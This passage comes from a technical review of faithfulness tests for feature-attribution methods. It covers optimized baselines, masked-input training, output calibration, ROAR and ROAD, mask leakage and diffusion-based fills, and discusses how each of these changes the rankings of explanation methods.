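To escape this trade-off, *Back to the Baseline* constructs a replacement for each network. The procedure fixes the strengths $a$ of the image's wave patterns at their average over the dataset, so that the result keeps some of the structure of a natural image. It then adjusts the positions $\varphi$ to bring the features in the penultimate layer, the one before the output, as close to zero as possible:

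$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi} \big\lVert h\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(a\,e^{i\varphi})\big) \big\rVert^2,$$

where $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the wave patterns back into an image. If the features reach zero, the last layer has nothing to work with and outputs only its built-in constants. The strangeness score then equals the length of the shortest feature vector among the training images, because that is the distance from zero to its nearest neighbour.

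The optimized image achieved a better trade-off than the existing replacements. Part of this advantage is by construction, since features near zero lower the raw outputs. *Back to the Baseline* acknowledges that the search may stop before it finds the best image. Nine networks trained on ImageNet produced very different images, so a comparison between networks would need a different replacement for each.

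A more basic limit is that the procedure makes the image empty only as a whole, while a hiding test places pieces of it next to pieces of a photograph. Even in a linear model, individual features can have different effects under two replacements that are both empty as a whole. Take $f(x) = x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ and the input $(1, 1, 1)$. The replacements $(0, 0, 0)$ and $(-3, 0, 1)$ both give an output of zero when they fill the whole input. With the first, hiding features 1, 2 and 3 one at a time lowers the output by 1, 2 and 3. With the second, it lowers the output by 4, 2 and 0, so the best order is reversed. *Back to the Baseline* does not use its optimized image to rank attribution methods, and it remains unknown whether the image would make rankings more stable.

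### Training on inputs with hidden features

A developer can also train the model on inputs that contain the replacement, so that it is familiar by the time of evaluation. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, did this for text classifiers by adding a copy of every training text with a random 50% to 95% of its words hidden and its original label kept.

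Their reason differs from the usual one. For a single trained model, they argue, the output clearly fell because someone replaced the features and this model responds that way. But people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. A classifier that never saw a mask token in training has learned nothing about it, so its response depends on accidents such as its random initial weights.

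Hase and colleagues first measured how much removing random words lowers accuracy. In standard models, the drop depended heavily on what replaced the words. On film reviews, setting a word's internal representation to zero lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than using a mask token. Filling the gaps with words from a language model was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best replacement, although the results look more like ordinary text. Accuracy is therefore an imperfect measure of how unfamiliar an input is to the model, since a plausible but wrong word may mislead a classifier more than an obvious gap.

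Training on texts with hidden words improved accuracy on such texts by up to 22.9 points and nearly erased the differences between the replacements. It lowered accuracy on complete texts by 0.7 points on average across six datasets.

Hase and colleagues scored eight attribution methods on both standard and specially trained models. They used a single feature replacement, so they did not compare rankings under different replacements. The methods' scores differed greatly between the two kinds of model, but their order changed much less. Across five datasets and two measures (sufficiency and comprehensiveness), the published scores give rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.98, and the same method came first in nine of the ten comparisons.

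That stability is partly due to the choice of methods. Five of the eight, including the usual winner, which the paper introduced, search directly for the set of words with the best test score. Among the others, LIME beat integrated gradients in all ten comparisons on both kinds of model, but its lead could shrink sharply, in one case from 23.8 points to 5.8.

### When familiarity changes the order

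Two image studies attribute more of the disagreement to unfamiliar inputs. In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) divided each image into 16 patches and hid one at a time. A method scores well if hiding the patches it rates highest causes the largest drops in the network's output. Before the test, they fine-tuned the network on images, half of which had one random patch hidden.

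Training on hidden patches can change which method ranks best. With the same replacement, the rankings before and after fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.89, but Grad-CAM and its relatives led on the original ResNet-50, while a version of integrated gradients led among the general-purpose methods on the fine-tuned model.

Hesse and colleagues also fine-tuned and tested the network with different replacements. The ranking with zeros, which look close to black, correlated at 0.99 with the ranking for random values and at 0.96 with the ranking for blur. They didn't report these correlations for the original network, so the stability may have causes other than fine-tuning. Hiding a single patch changes an image much less than hiding most of it, and Stassin and colleagues found fairly stable rankings in their patch test without fine-tuning.

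Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) give more direct evidence in *F-Fidelity* that unfamiliar inputs can reverse a ranking. They took a heatmap from a standard method and replaced 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of it with noise. This gives six versions whose correct order is known, assuming that noise makes a heatmap worse. They then hid the most relevant pixels in three ways: all of them, as in the plain test; only a limited random share of them; or a limited share with a network fine-tuned on random masks.

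The table shows the correlation with the correct order, with signs arranged so that 1 is perfect.

| Images and original heatmap | Plain test | Limited hiding | Limited hiding and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-100, squared SmoothGrad | 0.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, squared SmoothGrad | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

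In the first row, the plain test almost exactly reversed the correct order of the heatmaps, probably because Grad-CAM highlights one compact region, while noise scatters the hidden pixels and makes the image look stranger, as in the example of methods A and B. Fine-tuning mattered most in that row. In the other three, hiding fewer pixels was enough. Strange-looking images do not affect every test equally. When Zheng and colleagues kept the most relevant pixels and hid the rest, even the plain test recovered the correct order on all four.

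### Is it still the same model?

A fine-tuned network has different weights from the original, so an explanation of the original can be correct even if it scores badly on the fine-tuned network. Jain and colleagues call the retrained network a surrogate and warn that findings about it may not hold for the original. Zheng and colleagues also use their fine-tuned network as a surrogate.

Hesse and colleagues found that fine-tuning their ResNet-50 changed the probability it assigned to the correct class by 0.049 on average. The original ResNet-50 and VGG-16, a different image network, differed by 0.133. The fine-tuned model's Grad-CAM heatmaps were also much closer to the original model's than to VGG-16's. The original and fine-tuned models therefore probably use similar features, but small differences can still matter when the attribution methods' scores are close.

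To avoid the problem, Hase and colleagues recommend that developers train the model on text with masked words from the start, then deploy and explain that same model. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) takes this approach with the language model RoBERTa. Training on masked words did not reduce performance on any of 16 datasets, and a statistical test confirmed that masked texts were no longer out-of-distribution. The approach helps developers who are still building a model, but an auditor can't use it to measure how well an attribution method explains a model already in use.

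The masks used in training may also differ from those used in the test, because all these procedures hide features at random, while masks based on a heatmap hide a particular pattern. In limited experiments, Hase and colleagues trained on masks from real explanations, but this took a lot of computation, and the resulting models were sometimes no more robust than standard ones.

### Recalibrating the outputs

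*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* leaves the network's weights alone and corrects only its outputs. If $z$ is the list of raw class outputs for an input with hidden features, the calibrator replaces it with

$$R(z) = Wz + b.$$

Training chooses the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ so that the corrected output matches the network's prediction for the complete input as closely as possible. This problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. For a brain-scan classifier with four classes, $W$ and $b$ contain only 20 numbers in total, and training took seconds. For a classifier with 1,000 classes, they would contain about a million, which brings a risk of overfitting. The correction works better with a separate calibrator for each fraction of features hidden.

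To measure missingness bias, the paper compares how often the model predicts each class. Let $p_c$ be the share of complete inputs that it assigns to class $c$, and $q_c$ the share after random features are hidden. The bias is

$$\sum_c q_c \ln \frac{q_c}{p_c}.$$

If a model predicts "tumour" and "healthy" equally often on complete scans but "healthy" 90% of the time on masked ones, the bias is 0.37.

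The paper tested the calibrator on eight medical datasets of images, exam questions and tables. The calibrator often left less bias than retraining, although retraining was best on the brain scans, with a bias of only 0.00067. A single calibrator used for every share of hidden features usually did worse than retraining. On two of the tabular datasets, a tree-based model's built-in support for missing values seemed to make the bias worse, so a model that accepts missing features does not necessarily handle them well.

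A low bias doesn't prove that the outputs are right, since the bias would be zero if masking switched equal numbers of predictions from "tumour" to "healthy" and from "healthy" to "tumour". A high bias isn't always an error either. If 60% of scans are healthy and the whole scan is hidden, the best guess is always "healthy", which gives a bias of 0.51.

On the brain scans, calibration also improved the sufficiency scores of LIME and SHAP. But sufficiency measures the difference between the outputs for complete and masked inputs, and the calibrator is trained to reduce that difference, so it would probably improve the score of a random heatmap too. The paper did not test whether calibration makes the rankings of methods more similar across different replacements.

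There is some reason to doubt that calibration would change the rankings. If a model has two classes, a calibrator might only shift and stretch the log odds, without reversing their direction. Every method has hidden the same number of features at each step of the test, so every method receives the same correction. If one method's curve lies below another's at every step for an image, it still does after calibration, so the ranking for that image can change only if the curves cross. The calibrator also has no information about whether a mask is compact or scattered, except through the model's outputs.

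The calibrated model has the same internal features as the original, so it is closer to the original than a retrained model is. But the paper itself says calibration "fundamentally alters" the classifier. The gradient of a corrected output is a weighted mix of the gradients of all the original outputs, so even saliency can give a different heatmap for the calibrated model.

### How much does unfamiliarity explain?

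Strange inputs don't seem to be the main cause of the disagreement. In the ResNet50 experiments of *Back to the Baseline*, insertion relied more on strange images than deletion did, but its rankings varied less with the replacement. Comparing architectures suggests the same. Vision transformers suffer much less from missingness bias, even with black patches, but their deletion rankings were as unstable as those of ResNet50. This comparison is weaker evidence because the two findings come from different transformers.

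Unfamiliar inputs are not necessary for the disagreement, because rankings can reverse in linear models simply when the replacement values change. The noisy heatmaps show that unfamiliarity can still be a major cause in deep networks, where it nearly reversed one ranking. Unfamiliarity therefore accounts for part of the disagreement, but the experiments do not show how much, because none of them ranked the same methods under several replacements both before and after making those replacements familiar to the model.

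Even that experiment could overstate the role of unfamiliarity. Covert and colleagues' result on randomly zeroed features implies that ideal training teaches a model to treat a replacement as "absent". After such training, two replacements should give the same ranking, whether they originally disagreed because they were unlike the training data or because they stood for different values.

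## Do retraining and filling from neighbouring pixels settle the ranking?

If grey patches confuse a network that has never seen them, a tester can train a new network on images that contain them. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known test of this kind, Remove and Retrain (ROAR). A later test, Remove and Debias (ROAD), keeps the original network and fills the gaps with values computed from neighbouring pixels. In one comparison of four related attribution methods, the method ranked lowest under ROAR came first when the fill changed.

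### Training a new network for every method

ROAR evaluates one attribution method as follows:

1. Train a network on the original images, and compute the method's scores for every image in the training set and the test set.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the dataset's mean colour.
3. Train a new network on the altered training images, starting from random weights.
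4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Lower accuracy is better, because it suggests that the method found the pixels that carry the information.

Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each setting and averaged their accuracy. They tested 18 attribution methods on ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs. The methods were variants of the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals as it works back through the network.

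Random removal shows how much retraining matters. The ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of complete ImageNet images correctly. When a random 90% of the pixels were replaced, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a network trained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore came from the first network's unfamiliarity with altered images, since the remaining tenth of the pixels was enough to recognize most objects.

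The table shows the new networks' accuracy on ImageNet after replacing 90% of the pixels.

| Pixels ranked by | Accuracy of the new network |
|---|---|
| Random order | 63.53% |
| Edge filter | 65.94% |
| Gradient | 66.75% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, applied to the gradient | 11.09% |
| VarGrad, applied to the gradient | 10.41% |

The three basic methods did worse than random order here. Ordinary SmoothGrad did not improve on the method it was applied to, and was often worse. Only SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the scores before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, clearly beat random order on all three datasets. Both worked best with the gradient on ImageNet and the food images, but with guided backpropagation on the bird images.

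### A new network can use different features

ROAR measures how much information about the class a new network can learn from the altered images, which can differ from the information the original network used. In the earlier example of two features that are always equal, the model uses only $x_1$. If a tester removes $x_1$ and retrains, the new model learns to use the copy, $x_2$, and accuracy does not fall. Correctly identifying $x_1$ therefore does not improve an explanation's ROAR score until both features are removed. Conditional resampling is similar in that it also measures what the visible features reveal.

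Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the two networks differ and that redundant features can hide a good explanation. They argue that a fall in accuracy still makes it very likely that the removed pixels were informative to the original network. To check the test, they generated data with 16 features, only four of which depended on the class, and fitted a linear model. They removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 that did not depend on the class. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it stayed the same until all 12 were gone, which they took as evidence that ROAR detects a bad ranking.

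The example can be read differently. Each feature also contained a multiple of the same random number $\eta$:

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10},$$

where $z$ determines the class, $\epsilon$ is independent noise, and $a$ is zero for the 12 features. Because $\eta$ appears in all 16 features, a fitted model generally gives weight to the 12 in order to cancel this noise in the other four. The original model did rely on them, and the fall without retraining reflects that. A new model can cancel the noise using only the four that remain, so it does not need the others. ROAR is right about which features predict the class, but the ordinary test is closer to right about what the original model was doing.

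Hooker and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, keeping the highest-scoring pixels and retraining, though they considered this version a poor way to tell methods apart. Oddly, when they ranked pixels in the bird photographs by integrated gradients averaged over noisy copies, retraining on either the top or the bottom 10% gave almost the same accuracy as retraining on complete images. Keeping the top 10% gave 65.36%, and removing the top 90%, which leaves the bottom 10%, gave 64.54%. Complete images gave 66.65%, and a random 10% of pixels gave only about 38%.

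### The shape of the hole can reveal the class

One explanation is that the new network learns from the shape of the hidden region. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* calls this class information leakage. Suppose a classifier is trained to detect whether an object is on the left or the right of a lawn. A good attribution method highlights the object, so the tester covers the left half in grey for one class and the right half for the other. The object is gone from every image, but a new network can still classify them all correctly from which half is grey. Its accuracy would stay high, which ROAR treats as evidence that the method missed the important pixels.

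The paper separates the two sources of information with an equation. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask that records which pixels were hidden, and $x'$ the altered image. The mutual information $I(A; B)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $A$ reduces the uncertainty about $B$. Then

$$I(x'; C) = I(x'; C \mid M) + I(M; C) - I(M; C \mid x').$$

The left side is the information a retrained network can learn from the altered image, and it largely determines the network's accuracy. The first term on the right is the information in the pixels once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask alone. The third is the part of the mask's information that is not visible in the altered image, so it is subtracted.

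In the lawn example with two equally common classes, the remaining half is always plain grass, so the first term is zero. The mask reveals the class, which is worth 1 bit. With a grey fill, the mask is plainly visible in the image and the third term is zero:

$$I(x'; C) = 0 + 1 - 0 = 1 \text{ bit},$$

and the new network can reach 100% accuracy. If the fill were perfect grass, the image would show no trace of the mask. The third term would be 1 bit, the total would be zero, and the network could only guess. Between these extremes, information limits accuracy without fixing it. With two equally common classes, half a bit allows the best classifier an accuracy between 75% and about 89%.

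The paper measured how much information about the class the masks contain, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A network given only the black-and-white masks from SmoothGrad integrated gradients classified almost 80% of images correctly, compared with about 85% for a network trained on the full images. A second, small network identified, with almost no errors, which pixels had been replaced by the mean colour, so the masks were easy to recover from the altered images.

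The accuracy curve for the same method suggests that the retrained networks used the masks. After retraining with the mean colour, accuracy was 74.94% with a tenth of the pixels replaced and 74.95% with half replaced. High accuracy from masks alone does not prove that the networks used them, since the remaining pixels might have been enough to classify the images.

This problem comes from training on masks produced by an attribution method. The fine-tuning experiments by Hesse and colleagues and by Hase and colleagues mostly avoided it because they used random masks, which contain no information about the class.

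### Filling each pixel from its neighbours

ROAD makes the mask harder to see. It assumes that each hidden pixel is a weighted mean of the eight pixels around it, and gives the four direct neighbours twice the weight of the four diagonal ones:

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\sum_{\text{direct}} x + \tfrac{1}{12}\sum_{\text{diagonal}} x.$$

The weights add up to 1. If all the neighbours are visible, the filled-in value is their weighted average. If some are also hidden, their values are unknown, so the tester writes one equation for each hidden pixel and solves them together as a linear system.

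For example, suppose that two hidden pixels $a$ and $b$ lie side by side across a vertical edge. Every visible pixel in $a$'s column and to its left is black (0), and every visible pixel in $b$'s column and to its right is white (1). Then

$$a = \tfrac{1}{6}b + \tfrac{1}{12}(1 + 1), \qquad b = \tfrac{1}{6}(3 + a) + \tfrac{1}{12}(1 + 1),$$

which gives $a = 2/7$ and $b = 5/7$. The sharp edge becomes a gradual one. ROAD then adds a little random noise, so that a network cannot detect hidden pixels by checking whether they are exact averages. In the terms used so far, this is imputing with noise added.

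*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* compared filling from neighbouring pixels with filling with the mean colour on CIFAR-10, using eight attribution methods: integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, and three averaged versions of each. The table shows rank correlations between pairs of tests.

| Tests compared | Mean colour | Neighbour fill |
|---|---|---|
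| Most and least relevant first, both retrained | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most and least relevant first, neither retrained | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Retrained and original network, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Retrained and original network, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When removed pixels were filled with the mean colour, the ranking from one removal order did not help predict the ranking from the other. The two rankings agreed moderately well when the pixels were filled from their neighbours instead, and retraining then made little difference to the ranking. The paper therefore recommends using the neighbour fill without retraining, a test called ROAD. Evaluating one attribution method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR.

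The top-ranked version of integrated gradients also changed. In the retrained most-relevant-first test with the mean colour, plain integrated gradients ranked first, followed by VarGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and SmoothGrad. With the neighbour fill, SmoothGrad ranked first, followed by plain integrated gradients, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. The correlation between the two rankings is −0.4. SmoothGrad's rise from last to first fits the leakage explanation, since its masks revealed the class so well.

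However, leakage cannot explain all of the improvement. Agreement between the two removal orders rose just as much, from 0.01 to 0.58, for a network that had not been retrained and so could not have learned what the shape of a mask means. Part of the gain probably comes from the neighbour fill doing less damage to the original network's predictions.

### How far retraining brings two replacements together

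The paper's appendix also ranks the same methods with two replacements, the mean colour and the neighbour fill, both on the original network and after retraining. The studies of unfamiliar inputs did not include this comparison. The table shows how well the rankings from the two replacements agreed on CIFAR-10 and on Food-101, a collection of larger food photographs.

| Images and removal order | Original network | Retrained networks |
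|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, most relevant first | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10, least relevant first | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| Food-101, most relevant first | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Food-101, least relevant first | −0.11 | 0.83 |

Making the replacement familiar to the model brought the rankings closer in all four cases. It removed most of the disagreement when the least relevant pixels were replaced first, but much of it remained when the most relevant pixels were replaced first. Leakage may be the reason, since only filling with the mean colour leaves the mask clearly visible. These figures support the view that unfamiliar inputs are a major cause of the disagreement, at least for these eight methods. They don't show that the rankings after retraining are correct, because retraining also changes what the test measures.

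The Food-101 results are less favourable to ROAD. Without retraining, which is how the paper recommends using ROAD, switching from the mean colour to the neighbour fill lowered the correlation between the rankings from the two removal orders from 0.32 to −0.03. The paper points out that the methods' curves lay close together on Food-101, so small differences could change their order. It also argues that perfect agreement may not be desirable, because one method could be good at finding important pixels and another at finding irrelevant ones. That is a fair point, but it also weakens the CIFAR-10 result as evidence that ROAD's ranking is right.

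Filling from neighbouring pixels also leaves the altered images unlike those the original network was trained on. The table below shows results for SmoothGrad integrated gradients on CIFAR-10, with the most relevant pixels replaced first.

| Pixels replaced | Mean colour, original network | Mean colour, retrained | Neighbour fill, original network | Neighbour fill, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
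| 10% | 44.06% | 74.94% | 67.66% | 69.72% |
| 50% | 14.67% | 74.95% | 45.63% | 67.52% |
| 90% | 10.90% | 65.18% | 24.55% | 60.37% |

With 10% of the pixels replaced, the neighbour fill shrinks the gap between the original and the retrained network from 31 percentage points to 2. At 50% it shrinks the gap from 60 points to 22, and at 90% from 54 to 36. As more pixels are replaced, the filled images become smooth blurs, which the original network was not trained on. ROAD's results are therefore more trustworthy when few pixels are replaced than when most are.

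### Pixels that count against the class

A retrained network can recover the class from pixels with negative scores, as well as from leakage through the mask, according to *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025), presented at the AAAI conference in 2026. Attribution methods such as integrated gradients give a negative score to a pixel that counts against the predicted class. When a tester removes pixels from the highest score down, these pixels stay until the end, and they are often part of the object. In a handwritten 7, for example, some strokes also look like a 1 and may count as evidence for it.

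Such a pixel can even raise the raw output for the right class. If it adds 1 to the raw output for "7" and 3 to the raw output for "1", the probability of "7" falls, because the network converts raw outputs into probabilities that add up to 1. The pixel then gets a negative score even though it helps to identify the digit.

Removing pixels by score can also make these features more informative. Suppose a feature appears in 40 of 100 images of class A and 80 of 100 images of class B. It is evidence for B, so it gets a negative score in the A images and a positive one in the B images. The tester removes it from the B images and leaves it in the A images, so every image with the feature in the new training set belongs to A. The feature now carries 0.24 bits of information about the class, up from 0.12. A less conspicuous fill does not prevent this, because the information is in the pixels that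 were not removed.

Cai and colleagues compared the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients on three image collections, leaving only 10% of the pixels visible. For the first column of rankings, they removed the top 90% of pixels, as in ROAR, and for the second they kept the top 10%. They retrained the network in both cases.

| Images | Removing the top 90%, best to worst | Keeping the top 10%, best to worst |
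|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients | Integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, gradient |
| CIFAR-10 | Gradient, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, gradient |
| STL10 (small photographs) | Integrated gradients, gradient, SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, gradient |

In the removal test, all three methods did worse than random order on every dataset, which reproduces the result of Hooker and colleagues. In the keeping test, all three beat random order, and their ranking was the same each time. On MNIST, the two tests rank the methods in exactly opposite orders. Cai and colleagues prefer the keeping test, which measures whether a method finds features that matter, not whether it finds all of them.

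They mainly argue that the keeping test gives the ranking that theory predicts, with integrated gradients on top because it compares the input with an explicit reference. This assumes part of what the test should establish. On CIFAR-10, integrated gradients also led SmoothGrad by 0.41 percentage points, less than the variation between repeated runs. The keeping test is also vulnerable to leakage, since a mask that reveals the class raises a method's rank, whereas in the removal test it lowers the rank. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* describes a useless explanation that hides the top of the image for one class and the bottom for the other. A retrained network could identify the class from the mask, and the explanation would get a perfect score.

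Negative scores also explain only part of the original ROAR results. Cai and colleagues note that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad produce no negative scores, which gives them an advantage over methods that do. But Hooker and colleagues had tried squaring the basic methods' scores without averaging. Squaring also removes the negative signs, yet it made those methods only slightly better than random order. Most of the advantage must have come from combining squaring with averaging.

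Cai and colleagues also propose adjusting only the network's last layer, using a tenth of the training images, which is about 100 times faster than full retraining and leaves most of the original network unchanged. They compared methods by the area between two curves, one for keeping the highest-scoring pixels and one for removing them. On ImageNet, a smoothed version of integrated gradients came first of six methods for both a ResNet50 and a transformer. Plain integrated gradients came second on the ResNet50 but fourth on the transformer, where it was barely better than random order.

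### Blurring a heatmap improves its score

The shape of the removed region also biases the results. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) randomly removed either scattered pixels or a single rectangle of the same area from bird photographs. With half of the image gone, retrained networks were right 70.99% of the time for scattered pixels but only 28.15% for the rectangle. With 90% gone, the figures were 61.95% and 5.33%. A network can infer scattered pixels from their neighbours, but it can't recover a whole bird hidden by a rectangle. Neither kind of removal used any information about the network, so ROAR would rate one uninformative heatmap far above another merely because it is compact.

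Song and colleagues then blurred the heatmaps of real attribution methods before the test. Blurring uses only the heatmap, so it cannot add information about the network, but it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. Across unblurred heatmaps, the smoothness of the masks accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported that smoothing its own method's heatmaps brought their ROAR results level with those of the leading methods.

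A better evaluation score after blurring can be legitimate, because averaging noisy attribution values across neighbouring pixels can bring each one closer to its true value without adding information. The rectangles are stronger evidence of bias, because they contain no signal to recover. The bias may also explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did well, since Hooker and colleagues described them as removing whole objects while the other methods removed more scattered pixels. Song and colleagues advise reporting the smoothness of the masks with the scores.

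The way ROAD fills in pixels exposes it to the same bias. It restores a single missing pixel almost perfectly from its eight neighbours, but it replaces a missing object with a blur. A method with scattered heatmaps therefore removes less information from the image than one with compact heatmaps, even if both hide the same number of pixels.

### ROAD on other networks and datasets

The CIFAR-10 results come from one network. In *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2024) built a larger benchmark called Meta-Rank. It ranks eight attribution methods in 26 test cases, each combining a dataset, a convolutional network and a removal order. They called a rank correlation above 0.8 strong, one between 0.6 and 0.8 moderate, and anything lower weak.

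With ordinary pixel removal, the rankings depended heavily on the network, the dataset and the removal order. Only 2 of 18 correlations between rankings were strong when just the network changed, and 5 of 18 when just the dataset changed. None of the nine correlations between the two removal orders was strong. The rankings were stable only between training stages of the same network.

Duan and colleagues repeated four of the cases with ROAD's fill, using a ResNet-18 on satellite images and an Inception-v4 on food photographs, each in both removal orders. They found no strong correlation between any of the four rankings and conclude that ROAD is not enough to give consistent rankings.

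That conclusion holds ROAD to a stricter standard than it was designed to meet. ROAD was meant to reconcile the two removal orders on a single network, and only two of the six pairs formed from the four cases test that. The other four pairs compare different networks on different datasets, where even a perfect test could rank methods differently because a method may suit one network better than another. The threshold is also high, since ROAD's own CIFAR-10 correlations between removal orders, 0.61 and 0.58, count as moderate and weak on Meta-Rank's scale.

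Other details in the supplement to *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* count more directly against ROAD. On the food photographs, LRP ranked best when the most relevant pixels were hidden first and worst when the least relevant were hidden first. For integrated gradients, gradient times input and several other methods, accuracy fell *faster* when the supposedly least relevant pixels were hidden first. Either these methods ordered the pixels wrongly, or the test did not measure what it should. The 33 seconds on CIFAR-10 were also for images of only 1,024 pixels, and computing time rose steeply with the number of hidden pixels because each one adds an equation to the system.

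Meta-Rank combines the rankings from all 26 cases. It counts how often each method beats each other method and converts the share of wins $P$ into log odds, $\ln\big(P/(1-P)\big)$. A method that beats another in 20 of 26 cases gets a lead of $\ln(20/6) = 1.2$. The final scores fit all these leads as well as possible. Gradient times input came first with a score of 2.32, followed by integrated gradients with 2.07. LRP was fifth, and deconvolution was last.

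Combining many cases evens out the peculiarities of individual networks and datasets, but not a bias that all the cases share. Duan and colleagues hope that diverse cases will also neutralize missingness bias, the tendency of hidden patches to push predictions towards unrelated classes. But all 26 cases removed pixels in the same way, so any method this favours could gain in every case. Blücher and colleagues had found a very different ranking of five methods, with LRP first and gradient times input last. They used the symmetric relevance gain, which combines the two removal orders on the same network. The two studies used different networks, images and replacements for the removed pixels, so they don't show which difference matters most.

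### Choosing ROAD to avoid unfamiliar inputs

Researchers still use ROAD because it takes little compute and supposedly avoids giving the model unfamiliar inputs. In *Smaller is Better*, a study of networks that recognize traffic signs, Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) chose ROAD over ROAR and the deletion and insertion scores because it "avoids distribution shifts caused by perturbations" and needs no retraining. However, the CIFAR-10 accuracies above indicate that ROAD's fill almost removes the shift when few pixels are missing, but leaves a large part of it when half or more are missing.

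The remaining shift matters more for Suwal and colleagues than for most users of ROAD, because they compared networks as well as attribution methods. They concluded that pruning, which removes a network's less important weights, makes its explanations more faithful. In their test, a faster fall in accuracy indicates a better explanation. But a pruned network might also lose accuracy faster because it is more sensitive to blur. Testing each network with randomly chosen pixels hidden would help to separate these two causes, since a difference between networks that appears with a random ranking cannot come from the explanations.

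## Do fills made by generative models give a better test?

ROAD's fill turns large gaps into smooth blurs, which ordinary classifiers were not trained on. A generative model can fill the same gap with grass, fur or sky that matches the rest of the photograph. The altered image is then more like the classifier's training images, but a realistic fill can put back the evidence the test was supposed to remove.

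### From noise to a plausible patch

Recent tests mostly use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. In a common procedure, the tester fills the hidden region with random noise. The model then changes the image in many small steps, each making it a little more like the training images. After every step, the tester copies the original visible pixels back, so only the hidden region changes.

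The generator produces a different fill for each sample of starting noise. Using one fill is imputing, while averaging the classifier's outputs over many fills is conditional resampling if the generator has learned the conditional distribution. The tester has to average the outputs rather than the fills, because averaging the fills produces another blurred image.

One random fill per image can be enough when the test covers many images. Suppose the model being explained outputs 0.9 for half of an image's plausible fills and 0.1 for the other half. Any single fill then gives an output 0.4 away from the average of 0.5, but these errors nearly cancel when averaged over 1,000 such images. Some generators always return the same fill for the same visible pixels, and their errors need not cancel.

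### Early uses

Generative fills first appeared inside attribution methods. In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (2018), Chang, Creager and colleagues searched for the smallest region that preserves a prediction when a generator fills in the rest of the image. They also ran an early hiding test with generative fills on 1,533 ImageNet photographs. Their method needed the fewest replaced pixels to lower the classifier's output, but they concede that using the same generator in the method and the test may have helped it.

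Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, used a generator to fill in removed features in occlusion, LIME and a third method. To measure how well different fills remove an object, they also cut the bird out of 1,000 photographs, filled the hole in four ways and checked how often a classifier still named the right species. It was right for 92.3% of the original photographs, 26.4% after blurring, 13.3% with grey, 8.9% with the generator's fill and 4.4% with noise. The generator's fill removed more information than blur or grey did. Noise lowered accuracy the most, but we can't tell from accuracy alone whether it removed more information or just confused the classifier.

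Generative fills also reduced missingness bias. When LIME greyed out parts of photographs, the classifier labelled about 20.5% of the altered images as jigsaw puzzle, maze or hen-of-the-wood (a mushroom). With the generator's fills, the predictions were spread almost evenly over the classes.

### Filling in the runner-up class

In *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025), Cohen, Chefer and Wolf masked the 10% to 50% of patches that an attribution method rated highest, then used Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, to fill them with the classifier's second-ranked class. The method gets credit only if the classifier then predicts that class, so a switch to any other class, such as "jigsaw puzzle", doesn't count.

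The new test changed the winner on all three convolutional networks that Cohen and colleagues tested. SmoothGrad ranked first with zeros, blur and the mean colour, but Grad-CAM or FullGrad, another gradient-based method, ranked first in the new test. Cohen and colleagues suspect SmoothGrad had won because its scattered heatmaps produce strange-looking images. That is plausible, but the new test may favour compact heatmaps, as ROAD does, because scattered patches are easier to restore.

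The scoring also relies partly on the attribution method being tested. After a successful switch, the tester computes a second heatmap with the same method and gives more credit if this heatmap highlights the filled region or pixels that already supported the second class. Without this step, the methods' scores were closer together. In a user study, the 22 participants overwhelmingly preferred the heatmaps of the methods that scored best on the new test, but this is evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness.

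### Faithfulness Under the Distribution

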